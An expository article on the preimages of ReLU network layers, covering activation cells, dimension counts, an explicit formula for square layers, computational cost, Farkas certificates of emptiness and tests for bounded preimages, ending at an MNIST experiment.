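# Preimages of ReLU network outputs: which inputs produce a given activation

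## ReLU layers and what a preimage is

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function of one variable, the activation function, to each sum. One of the most common activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, attribute its popularity to the fact that it is quick to compute and behaves well in training. Because ReLU replaces every negative number with the same value, many different inputs can give the same output. The set of all inputs that produce a given output is the preimage of that output.

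If a layer gives two inputs the same output, no later layer can tell them apart, because later layers receive only that output. This can help or hurt a classifier. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, point out that a network often needs to discard uninformative differences, but they count it as a flaw if a change that alters the meaning of an input hardly affects the network's features. Vallin and colleagues give a necessary condition for separating two classes, which is that no layer sends members of both to the same output. If the aim is to recover the input, giving different inputs the same output always loses information. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, starts from the fact that a representation keeps all the information in its input only if distinct inputs have distinct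 outputs.

### From one unit to many

A ReLU layer with n inputs and m units is the map

y = max(Wx + b, 0),

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. The vector x holds the n inputs. The matrix W holds the weights, with one row for each unit and one column for each input, and the bias b adds one constant per unit. Training sets W and b; for questions about preimages they stay fixed. The value Wx + b is the pre-activation, and y, which has zeros in place of the negative entries, is the activation. A unit is active for an input if its entry of y is positive.

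A ReLU unit with two inputs, weights 1 and 2, and bias −2 computes y = max(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, 0). Its pre-activation, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, is zero on the line through (2, 0) and (0, 1). On one side of the line the pre-activation is positive, and y equals it. On the line and everywhere on the other side, y is 0. For example, the origin has pre-activation −2 and the point (−100, −100) has pre-activation −302, but both have activation 0.

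The unit also loses information where its pre-activation is positive, though less than where it is negative. Moving an input in the direction (2, −1), parallel to the line, leaves x₁ + 2x₂ unchanged. The directions that a matrix sends to zero form its kernel, so the kernel of the one-row matrix (1 2) consists of the multiples of (2, −1). The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. With n inputs, the kernel has dimension n minus the rank. A layer with fewer units than inputs therefore has directions along which its pre-activation does not change, whatever activation function follows.

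Each row of W and the matching entry of b define the boundary for one unit in the layer. With n inputs, the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat set of dimension n − 1 (a plane when n = 3), and the unit is active on the half-space to one side of it. The activation pattern of an input is the list of units that are active for it, and a cell is the set of inputs that share one pattern. The layer is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) inside a cell, where it equals Wx + b with the inactive units' rows and biases set to zero.

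A polyhedron is the solution set of finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. Every cell is a polyhedron, possibly with part of its boundary missing, because an active unit has a strictly positive pre-activation and the cell excludes points where that value is zero. If all biases are zero, every hyperplane of a single layer passes through the origin, so the regions are cones. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) note in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that the regions are cones for networks without biases in general.

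A layer with m units has 2ᵐ conceivable activation patterns, but some may be geometrically impossible. Three lines in general position (no two parallel, no three through one point) cut the plane into seven cells, an example from *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023). Three units on two inputs therefore realise seven of the eight patterns when their boundary lines are in general position. Cells can also be very thin. A layer that computes max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) from one input x has one cell for positive numbers, one for negative numbers, and one containing only 0, where neither unit is active.

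The literature often calls such pieces "linear regions". Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in use, and they attribute confusion and even minor flaws in earlier papers to the differences. Some definitions depend on the activation pattern, others only on the function the network computes. The definitions also differ on whether a region must be connected or full-dimensional. A cell, as defined above, is an activation region in their terminology.

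### The preimage of a point and of a set

The preimage of an output y is the set

{x : max(Wx + b, 0) = y}.

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs whose outputs lie in that set. The preimage of a single output or a set of outputs is usually written with f⁻¹, although the map f need not have an inverse function. In *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Carlsson (2019) states that the preimage of a single output can be empty, contain one input, or be a whole domain of the input space.

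In the one-unit example, no input gives the output −1, so its preimage is empty. The preimage of 3 is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, and the preimage of 0 is the half-plane x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2. The preimage of the interval [1, 3] is the strip between the parallel lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 5. Extending the interval to [0, 3] turns the strip into the half-plane x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 5, because every point with x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 gives the output 0.

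Adding a second unit, with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ + 1, gives two boundary lines that cross at (0, 1) and cut the plane into four wedges. Only the input (3, 1) gives the output (3, 3), because two active units supply two independent equations. For the output (3, 0), the first unit still supplies an equation, x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, but the second supplies only the inequality x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≤ 0. The solutions form a ray that starts at (1, 2) and runs up and to the left. The preimage of (0, 0) is an entire wedge. Vallin and colleagues prove that, for layers with as many units as inputs and linearly independent rows, the dimension of the preimage equals the number of zeros in the output.

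Since such a preimage of one layer is a polyhedron, linear programming can determine how far it extends in a chosen direction. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Algorithms solve it in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Every input has exactly one output, so the preimages of different outputs never overlap, and together they fill the input space. Forets and Schilling (2023) state in *The inverse problem for neural networks* that the preimage of a set's image always contains the original set and can contain more. For example, the one-unit layer above maps the origin to 0, but the preimage of 0 is a half-plane. A set is sure to equal the preimage of its image if the map is injective, meaning it sends different inputs to different outputs.

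### Activation functions that lose nothing

Replacing ReLU with a strictly increasing activation function separates the information lost to ReLU from the information lost to the weights. Leaky ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small positive constant such as 0.01, while tanh maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1. Both are strictly increasing, so each value they take comes from exactly one pre-activation, and any loss must occur in the weight matrix. The preimage of an output is then the solution set of Wx + b = z for a single vector z, which is empty, a point, or a shifted copy of the kernel of W.

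With a leaky ReLU in place of the ReLU, the preimage of every output of the one-unit layer is a line, never a half-plane. The two-unit layer, whose matrix has rank 2, no longer maps different inputs to the same output. *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same contrast in statistical terms. If the pre-activations contain all the input's information about the quantity to predict, applying a one-to-one function such as the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) preserves that information, but applying a ReLU may not.

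GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in language models, are not injective. As the pre-activation decreases from zero, their output dips slightly below zero and then rises back towards it, so two different negative inputs can share an output. Behrmann and colleagues' 2018 statement that basically all common activation functions other than ReLU are injective therefore no longer holds. Still, GELU and SiLU map at most two inputs to the same value, while ReLU maps an entire half-line to zero. A leaky ReLU is injective, but its inverse can be unstable because it shrinks the differences that a ReLU would erase.

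### Cells, equivalent weights and reconstructions

The same hyperplanes shape both cells and preimages in input space. Inputs in one cell share a pattern, but their activations usually differ, so a cell can contain many preimages. In the two-unit example, the cell where only the first unit is active is a wedge. Its outputs are (t, 0) for every positive t, and the preimage of each output is a separate ray, so the wedge contains infinitely many preimages. The cell where neither unit is active has the single output (0, 0), so the whole cell is the preimage of that output.

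A preimage under a single layer lies inside one cell, because the activation determines which units are active, but a preimage under several layers can span more than one cell. Stargalla and colleagues give a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, which computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). The network has seven cells. Its output is 0 on the quarter-plane where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, and also on the half-line where x₂ = 0 and x₁ > 0. Working through the activation patterns shows that this preimage consists of three cells: the quarter-plane without its lower edge, that edge, and the half-line. Although each cell is convex, by a lemma in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the preimage is not, meaning that a straight segment between two of its points can leave it. The same paper notes that many cells can merge into one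 linear region when the ReLUs set an entire layer to zero.

A preimage is a set of inputs for fixed weights, and it differs from the set of weights that compute a given function. Many choices of weights can compute the same function. For example, the function doesn't change if we double a unit's weights and bias and halve the weight that the next layer gives to that unit, or if we swap two units along with their connections. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) shows that for architectures whose layers never grow wider, permutation and rescaling are the only weight transformations that preserve the function. Knowing which weights compute the same function does not tell us which inputs produce a given activation, or vice versa.

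The confusion most relevant to the subject's history is between a preimage, which is a set of inputs, and a reconstructed input, which is a single input. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust an image until its representation closely matches a target, with a penalty that favours natural-looking images. Different runs can end at different images, which they use to explore what the network treats as equivalent. Each run returns only one image, and because the match is approximate, that image may lie just outside the exact preimage. The penalty also steers the search away from members of the preimage that look like noise. Failing to find some kind of image this way therefore does not prove that the preimage contains none.

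### Where the question came from

The study of complete preimages in ReLU networks began with *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017). This workshop paper gave a procedure for computing the complete preimage of a fully connected layer's activities from the weights alone. It presents this as a complement to Mahendran and Vedaldi's work, which had used heuristic optimisation to find examples of preimages. The abstract describes preimages, in the most general case, as piecewise linear manifolds (surfaces made of flat pieces), possibly with several branches. The empirical evaluation was still under way at the time.

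Maire (1999) had already run polyhedra backwards through trained networks in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, to extract readable rules from them at a time when sigmoid activations were the norm. Forets and Schilling suspect that later researchers largely overlooked the work because it relied on piecewise-affine approximations of the sigmoid, whereas a ReLU is already piecewise affine. They also note that the earlier methods assumed bounded inputs, bounded activations or activation functions that reach every value, assumptions that exclude the ReLU. The 2017 procedure works directly with the ReLU. Carlsson's 2019 paper recapitulates and extends it, describing the preimage of a layer's output using a basis derived from the layer's hyperplanes.

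## The preimage of a single layer's output

Suppose we know a layer's weights, biases and output y, but not its input. Each entry of y restricts the input, and a positive entry restricts it more than a zero does. If unit i has a positive output yᵢ, its pre-activation must be exactly yᵢ. If its output is 0, its pre-activation may be 0 or any negative number. Let W₊, b₊ and y₊ be the rows of W and the entries of b and y that belong to the positive outputs, and let W₀ and b₀ be those that belong to the zero outputs. The preimage of y is then the set of all x that satisfy

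W₊x + b₊ = y₊ and W₀x + b₀ ≤ 0.

Behrmann and colleagues write the preimage as this mixed system of equations and inequalities. They add that further inequalities can express prior knowledge about the input, such as that no pixel is negative.

The preimage is convex for any W. If two inputs have the same output y, the pre-activation at any point on the segment between them is a weighted average of the pre-activations at the two ends. A unit with a positive output has the same pre-activation at both ends, so it has that pre-activation in between too. A unit with output 0 has a pre-activation of at most 0 at both ends, so the average is also at most 0 and the output stays 0. For example, if a single layer gives two photographs the same output, it also gives that output to every weighted average of the two images.

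### Counting dimensions

The solutions of the equations W₊x + b₊ = y₊, if there are any, form a shifted copy of the kernel of W₊, with dimension n − rank(W₊). The inequalities can only remove solutions, so the preimage has dimension at most n − rank(W₊). It reaches this bound if some input in the preimage gives every zero unit a strictly negative pre-activation, because the equations and inequalities then still hold after any small enough move from that input within the kernel of W₊.

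The dimension can be less than the bound only if some inequality holds with equality throughout the preimage. In the earlier layer that computes max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), the output (0, 0) gives no equations, so the bound is 1, but the inequalities x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 together leave only x = 0. Linear programming can find such cases by minimising each zero unit's pre-activation over the preimage. If the minimum is 0, the pre-activation is 0 throughout the preimage, and the unit's row is included with W₊ when computing the rank. Finding the exact dimension therefore takes at most one linear program per zero output.

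A zero output thus gives an inequality where a positive output would give an equation. Losing an equation lowers the rank of the active rows by one, or not at all if the other active rows already determine that unit's pre-activation. So when a layer has many more units than inputs, its output can contain many zeros and still determine the input uniquely.

### An example with three units

For example, a layer with two inputs and the units ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) has three boundary lines, which are the two coordinate axes and the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). They enclose a triangle, inside which all three units are active.

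For the output (2, 0, 0), the first unit gives x₁ = 2, the second gives x₂ ≤ 0, and the third gives 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which becomes x₂ ≥ −1 when x₁ = 2. The preimage is therefore the segment x₁ = 2, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0. This agrees with the dimension count, since W₊ is the single row (1 0), which has rank 1, and 2 − 1 = 1.

Nearby outputs can have much smaller preimages. If the third output is a small positive number t instead of 0, then 1 − x₁ − x₂ = t, and the only input with output (2, 0, t) is (2, −1 − t). As t shrinks to 0, this point approaches the lower end of the segment, but at t = 0 the preimage is the entire segment. The same happens at the upper end, because only (2, t) has output (2, t, 0).

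The output (1, 0, 0) has the same active row as (2, 0, 0), so its bound is also 1. However, substituting x₁ = 1 into the two inequalities gives x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, so the preimage is the single point (1, 0).

### A formula for square layers

If a layer has as many units as inputs and its rows are linearly independent, W has an inverse and the preimage has an explicit formula. Carlsson derived it geometrically in 2019, but the algebra is short. Every vector z is the pre-activation of exactly one input, x = W⁻¹(z − b). To produce the output y, z must equal y in the positive entries, and in each zero entry i it may equal −αᵢ for any αᵢ ≥ 0. Substituting this z gives

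x = W⁻¹(y − b) − Σ αᵢcᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the zero outputs and cᵢ is column i of W⁻¹. The preimage therefore consists of the point W⁻¹(y − b) plus all non-negative combinations of the columns of −W⁻¹ that belong to the zero outputs.

Moving an input along cᵢ changes only the pre-activation of unit i. The vector cᵢ points along the line where the hyperplanes of all the other units meet. Carlsson uses these vectors as a basis of the input space, called the dual basis, and points each one towards the side where its own unit is inactive. Vallin and colleagues identify the vectors with the columns of W⁻¹, which point the opposite way.

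Carlsson's stated assumption, that no two hyperplanes are parallel, is too weak once there are three or more inputs. If a third input with weight zero is added to the three-unit example, the boundary lines become three planes. No two are parallel, but they surround a triangular prism and have no common point, and W has no inverse. The formula needs linearly independent rows, which is the condition Vallin and colleagues impose.

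The two-unit layer from the previous section, with pre-activations x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 and x₁ − x₂ + 1, shows the formula at work. The rows of W are (1, 2) and (1, −1), and b = (−2, 1). The columns of W⁻¹ are

c₁ = (1/3, 1/3) and c₂ = (2/3, −1/3).

For the output (3, 0), y − b is (5, −1), so the starting point is 5c₁ − c₂ = (1, 2). Only the second output is zero, so the preimage consists of the points

(1, 2) − αc₂ = (1 − 2α/3, 2 + α/3), with α ≥ 0.

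This is the ray that the equation and the inequality gave earlier. The second unit's pre-activation is −α. At α = 3, for example, the input is (−1, 3) and its pre-activation is (3, −3).

Carlsson also restricts the inputs to non-negative values. This condition holds automatically when the inputs are the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, and it can change the preimage a great deal. The ray for (3, 0) now stops at α = 3/2, where x₁ reaches 0, leaving only the segment from (1, 2) to (0, 2.5). The preimage of (0, 0) shrinks from a wedge to its corner, (0, 1), because both edges of the wedge lead towards negative x₁. No non-negative input produces (0, 6), because the starting point 2c₁ + 5c₂ = (4, −1) has a negative second coordinate, and moving along −c₁ makes it more negative.

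Without the restriction, the formula gives at least one input for every output with no negative entries, and an unbounded set of inputs whenever any entry is zero. Once the restriction is added, the formula no longer shows whether the preimage is empty or bounded, so this needs a separate test.

### A layer as a projection onto a cone

Vallin and colleagues use the same vectors to describe how the layer maps inputs forward. For a square layer with independent rows, all the hyperplanes meet at one point, x₀ = −W⁻¹b. Any input can be written as x₀ + Σ λᵢcᵢ, where the coefficients λᵢ are its pre-activations. The inputs whose coefficients are all non-negative form a polyhedral cone with its tip at x₀.

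The layer then works in two steps. The first replaces every negative coefficient with zero, which moves an input outside the cone to the cone's boundary and leaves an input inside the cone unchanged. The second applies the affine map Wx + b, which carries the cone onto the set of non-negative vectors. This reverses the usual order, in which the affine map comes before the ReLU. Because the affine map is one-to-one, the layer loses information only in the first step.

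In the two-unit example the tip is (0, 1). The input (−1, 3) has coefficients 3 and −3, so the projection sets the negative coefficient to zero and sends the input to (0, 1) + 3c₁ = (1, 2). The affine map then takes (1, 2) to (3, 0). The projection moves inputs parallel to the vectors whose coefficients are negative, so it need not send an input to the nearest point of the cone, which for (−1, 3) would be (0.5, 1.5).

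The preimage formula reverses this projection. The point W⁻¹(y − b) lies in the cone, and the preimage of y is the set of all inputs that the projection sends to that point. If the point lies in the interior of the cone, the preimage is that point alone. If it lies on the boundary, the preimage extends outwards from it. The hyperplanes divide the input space into 2ⁿ full-dimensional regions, and the layer flattens all of them except the interior of the cone into fewer dimensions.

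In *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks*, Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2024) later dropped the affine step and built networks from projections alone, having shown that a ReLU network with the same number of layers can compute the same function. They also remarked that many affine maps generate the same cone, since rescaling its vectors by positive constants or reordering them leaves the cone unchanged. Two layers with the same cone therefore group inputs into the same preimages and differ only in which output they assign to each preimage.

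The description also holds for layers with fewer units than inputs, as long as the rows of W are linearly independent. Vallin and colleagues first project the input perpendicularly onto the space spanned by these rows, which removes its component in the kernel of W, and then apply the cone projection within that space. Each preimage therefore also extends in every direction in the kernel. For the single unit with pre-activation x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, the preimage of 3 is the line through (1, 2) with direction (2, −1).

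When a layer has more units than inputs, its hyperplanes generally have no common point, so there is no single cone to project onto. In the three-unit example, the three lines form a triangle. The preimage of the output (2, 0, 0) is a bounded segment, even when the inputs may be negative. The formula for square layers cannot produce such a set, but the equations and inequalities describe it without any change.

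### What it costs to compute a preimage

Carlsson observes that finding the preimage for a fully connected layer means intersecting an affine subspace with a polytope, a problem he calls exponential in the number of inputs and "therefore intractable". This seems at odds with the 2017 paper, in which Carlsson and colleagues had offered a procedure for the complete preimage of such layers. Whether the problem is intractable depends on what one wants to compute.

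Writing down the constraints takes almost no computation, since we only sort the units by whether their outputs are positive or zero and copy out the corresponding rows. Checking whether an input belongs to the preimage takes one pass through the layer, or about mn multiplications.

Finding an input in the preimage is harder, but still takes only polynomial time. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) show in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that if a layer can produce the given output exactly, a linear program recovers a suitable input. They contrast this with the common approach of adjusting an input by gradient descent until its output matches, which can get stuck even for one layer because the error is not a convex function of the input. For the single unit above, the pre-activation at the origin is −2. Small changes to the input there leave the output at 0, so gradient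 descent towards the output 3 never moves, whereas the linear program only has to satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) contains the same result with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. There, the data are fixed and the problem is to find weights for a single ReLU that fit the data perfectly. Each data point gives an equation or an inequality, as each unit does here, and a polynomial-time algorithm either finds weights that satisfy all of these constraints or shows that none exist.

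On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs, one of the advances that Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. Its number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound that depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. In older polynomial-time methods, the number of operations could also grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. For a ReLU layer, the new bound depends only on n and m, however many digits the weights have.

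The exponential amount of computation arises when describing the same set in a different way. Strub (2026), in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, distinguishes between describing a polyhedron by linear inequalities and describing it by vertices (corner points) and extreme rays. The formula for square layers gives the second description, with a single vertex, plus one ray for each zero output. Both descriptions of such a layer's preimage are therefore short when the inputs may take any value, and the second takes little more computation than inverting a matrix. Carlsson's remark does not hold in this case in either sense.

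It can hold once the inputs must be non-negative. Suppose a layer has n inputs and one unit ReLU(xᵢ − 1) for each. Its outputs are all zero when no input exceeds 1, so the preimage of the zero output is the cube 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, which has 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ vertices. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image, that makes 1,568 inequalities and about 10²³⁶ vertices. That is too many vertices to list, but the inequalities describe the cube completely and make it easy to check whether an image belongs to it. Carlsson contrasts such layers with convolutional ones, whose regular geometry he expects to make preimages easier to handle. The example counts against this contrast because its weight matrix is the identity, which is the simplest convolution and the one with which his three-dimensional illustrations begin.

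Since no algorithm can list 2ⁿ vertices in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, it is fairer to measure the running time against the length of the list. The easy case is then a simple polyhedron, in which exactly n facets (the flat faces of highest dimension) meet at each vertex. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) gives a running time proportional to vfn for a simple polytope with v vertices and f facets in n dimensions. A full-dimensional preimage is simple unless the weights and biases make extra hyperplanes pass through one of its vertices. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, a 2002 survey, listed the case of general polytopes as open. For unbounded polyhedra, *Forbidden vertices* (2013) cites a result that deciding whether another vertex exists, given some of the vertices, is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Checking a finished list takes somewhat less time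 than producing it, though the check still has to go through every vertex. In most of Strub's experiments, a formally verified checker confirmed that a list was complete 1.5 to more than 5 times as fast as a standard program could compute one.

Another description that takes a lot of computation gives explicit bounds on each input coordinate in turn. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022) derives these bounds by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by combining every lower bound on that variable with every upper bound. If 20 inequalities split evenly into lower and upper bounds, eliminating one variable leaves 100. If the even split persists, the next two eliminations leave 2,500 and then more than 1.5 million, many of them redundant. In the worst case, the amount of computation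 grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables eliminated.

Nancy and colleagues' method requires a lot of computation partly because they keep the output y as a symbol to obtain one formula for all outputs. They must therefore solve a separate system for each of the 2ᵐ possible sign combinations. When y is a known vector, its entries show which units are active, so only one of those systems has to be solved.

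## When the preimage is empty, a point, a bounded region or an unbounded one

Changing one bias in the three-unit layer can shrink a preimage from a region to a point and then to nothing. Suppose the third unit is ReLU(c − x₁ − x₂), while the other two remain ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The earlier example had c = 1. An input gives the output (0, 0, 0) if

x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ c.

| Third unit | Inputs for which every output is zero |
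|---|---|
| ReLU(−1 − x₁ − x₂) | the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) |
| ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | only (0, 0) |
| ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | none |
| no third unit | the whole quadrant where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 |

The preimage of a single layer's output is either empty, a point, a larger bounded region or an unbounded region. Rank computations and linear programs can determine which.

### When no input gives the output

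If y has a negative entry, its preimage is empty, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The preimage is also empty if the equations from the positive entries contradict each other. With c = 1, the three pre-activations add up to 1 for every input, so no input gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.6), whose entries add up to 1.1. The input (0.2, 0.3) does give (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). In general, the equations have a solution exactly when appending y₊ − b₊ to W₊ as an extra column does not raise the rank.

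Inequalities can conflict too. For the all-zero output with c = 1, they are x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, so no input satisfies all three. The multipliers in this sum, (1, 1, 1), form a Farkas certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a certificate exists whenever finitely many linear inequalities have no common solution.

A certificate can combine equations with inequalities. The multiplier of an equation may have either sign, but that of an inequality must not be negative, since a negative one would reverse the inequality. For an output y with no negative entries, the preimage is empty exactly when there are vectors λ and μ, with μ ≥ 0, such that

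λᵀW₊ + μᵀW₀ = 0 and λᵀ(y₊ − b₊) − μᵀb₀ < 0.

The first condition makes the left side of the combined inequality 0, and the second makes the right side negative, so no x satisfies it. The output (0.5, 0, 0) with c = 1 is an example. The equation x₁ = 0.5 has solutions on its own, and so do the inequalities x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1, but adding all three gives 0 ≤ −0.5. The preimage of (t, 0, 0) is empty for t between 0 and 1, a point at t = 1, and a segment of length t − 1 for t > 1.

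A Farkas certificate makes an empty preimage as easy to verify as a non-empty one. Running one of its inputs through the layer proves that a preimage is non-empty, and checking the certificate's multipliers proves that it is empty. Either check takes about mn multiplications. MOSEK, a maker of optimisation software, notes that finding the conflicting constraints by hand can be almost impossible in a large problem.

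Programs that verify neural networks use the same certificates. To show that no input violates a given property, such a program splits the problem into cases and tries to show that the constraints in each case have no solution. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that a violating input needs no further proof, because anyone can run it through the network, but that each case without a solution needs its own vector of multipliers. A worked example in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has the same rows as the three-unit layer. Its constraints are z₁ ≤ 1/4, z₂ ≤ 1/4 and −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −7/12, and adding them with multipliers (1, 1, 1) gives 0 ≤ −1/12.

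### When exactly one input gives the output

A preimage has dimension at most n − rank(W₊). If W₊ has rank n, which requires at least n active units, a non-empty preimage is therefore a single point, and solving the equations gives the input.

When W₊ has a lower rank, the preimage can still be a point if the inequalities rule out every other input. Suppose x is in the preimage and we move a short distance from it in a direction d. The output stays the same only if W₊d = 0 and no zero unit becomes active. A zero unit with a negative pre-activation at x stays inactive if the move is short enough, but one with a pre-activation of exactly 0 stays inactive only if the move does not raise that pre-activation. So x is the only input with its output exactly when every nonzero d changes an active pre-activation or raises a pre-activation that is exactly 0.

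With c = 0, all three pre-activations are 0 at the origin. A direction d that raises none of them must satisfy d₁ ≤ 0, d₂ ≤ 0 and d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0, so d = 0. With c = −1, all three pre-activations are negative at (−0.2, −0.2), so the input can move a little in any direction without changing the output.

Behrmann and colleagues conclude that inequalities almost never reduce a preimage to a point in practice, unless someone designs the layer that way. At least n + 1 hyperplanes in n dimensions would have to pass through one point, which hyperplanes in general position do not do. Similarly, if an input comes from a continuous distribution, a unit with non-zero weights has zero probability of having a pre-activation of exactly 0, so only the rank of W₊ determines whether the preimage is a point. Layers without biases are an exception, since all their hyperplanes pass through the origin. In the layer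 with c = 0, for example, rescaling the weights by any positive factors leaves (0, 0) as the only input with an all-zero output.

### Bounded and unbounded preimages

Starting from an input in the preimage, we can travel forever in a direction d without leaving it if

W₊d = 0 and W₀d ≤ 0.

Both conditions are necessary for the outputs to stay fixed along the whole ray, because changing an active unit's pre-activation changes its output, and a zero unit's pre-activation eventually becomes positive if it rises steadily. Together they are also sufficient. An unbounded polyhedron contains a ray, so a non-empty preimage is bounded exactly when d = 0 is the only direction that meets both conditions. The uniqueness test above is the same but omits the zero units whose pre-activation is strictly negative at x.

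The conditions do not depend on the biases or the sizes of the positive outputs. So for all outputs of a layer with zeros in the same places, the nonempty preimages are either all bounded or all unbounded. In the example, the all-zero output gives the conditions d₁ ≤ 0, d₂ ≤ 0 and d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0 for every value of c. Only d = 0 satisfies them, even when c = 1 and the preimage is empty, so the test for emptiness has to come first. Without the third unit, d = (−1, 0) meets the remaining conditions, and the quadrant extends forever in that direction.

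### Omnidirectional weights

Behrmann and colleagues call a matrix A omnidirectional if x = 0 is the only solution of Ax ≤ 0. Equivalently, every open half-space with the origin on its boundary contains at least one row of A. If a layer's weight matrix W is omnidirectional, moving far enough in any direction activates at least one unit. If the all-zero output has a nonempty preimage, that preimage is bounded exactly when W is omnidirectional.

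If some units are active, the input can move only within the kernel of W₊, so the rows of W₀ need to be omnidirectional only there. Behrmann and colleagues choose an orthonormal basis of this kernel and rewrite the rows of W₀ in its coordinates. For the output (2, 0, 0) with c = 1, the kernel of W₊ consists of the multiples of (0, 1). In this coordinate, the inactive rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1) become the numbers 1 and −1. Raising x₂ far enough activates one unit and lowering it far enough activates the other, so the preimage is a bounded segment.

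Equivalently, a matrix is omnidirectional exactly when the origin lies in the interior of the convex hull of its rows, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) are the corners of a triangle around the origin. Without the third row, the hull is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which does not contain the origin. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) defines omnidirectional matrices by this hull condition.

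A convex hull has an interior in n dimensions only if it has at least n + 1 corners, so an omnidirectional matrix has more rows than columns. A layer with no more units than inputs therefore has no bounded preimages other than single points. If r units are active, the kernel of W₊ has dimension at least n − r, and at most n − r units are inactive. These are too few to surround the origin in that kernel unless its dimension is zero.

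Behrmann and colleagues check the condition with a linear program that looks for non-negative weights, one for each rewritten row, that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the rows zero. If such weights exist, the origin lies in the hull, but it might lie on the boundary rather than in the interior. They assume that this does not happen, but it does with the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights 1/2, 1/2 and 0 satisfy the program, yet moving in the direction (0, −1) raises none of the pre-activations. If these are the inactive rows and no unit is active, the program classifies an unbounded preimage as bounded.

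Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser give a test without this gap in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022). They study the cells of deep networks because ReLU classifiers can make overconfident predictions in unbounded regions, but their lemma applies to any non-empty polyhedron. The lemma requires a positive multiplier for every row, which excludes the weights 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In practice, the multipliers are required to be at least 1, because a linear program cannot handle strict inequalities and scaling up all the multipliers together doesn't change the result.

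The same idea works for a preimage without rewriting any rows. A non-empty preimage is bounded exactly when W has rank n and there are vectors λ and μ, with every entry of μ at least 1, such that

λᵀW₊ + μᵀW₀ = 0.

To see that these conditions are sufficient, take any d with W₊d = 0 and W₀d ≤ 0. Multiplying the equation by d gives μᵀW₀d = 0. Every entry of μ is positive and every entry of W₀d is at most 0, so W₀d = 0. Then Wd = 0, and because W has rank n, d = 0.

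Numerical errors can still make the result wrong. Ponomarchuk and colleagues found that a basic solver in the Python library SciPy failed on some of their linear programs, while another solver, HiGHS, succeeded. They also warn that identical rows can lead to wrong answers and should be removed. Repeated rows don't affect the lemma, so this is presumably a numerical problem too.

### A count on handwritten digits

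Behrmann and colleagues applied their test to a network trained on MNIST, whose 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits give 784 inputs. The network had hidden ReLU layers of 3,500 and 784 units and an output layer of ten. They chose 3,500 units for the first layer so that roughly 784 of them would likely be active. For each test image, they counted the first layer's positive outputs and determined whether the preimage of its activation was bounded.

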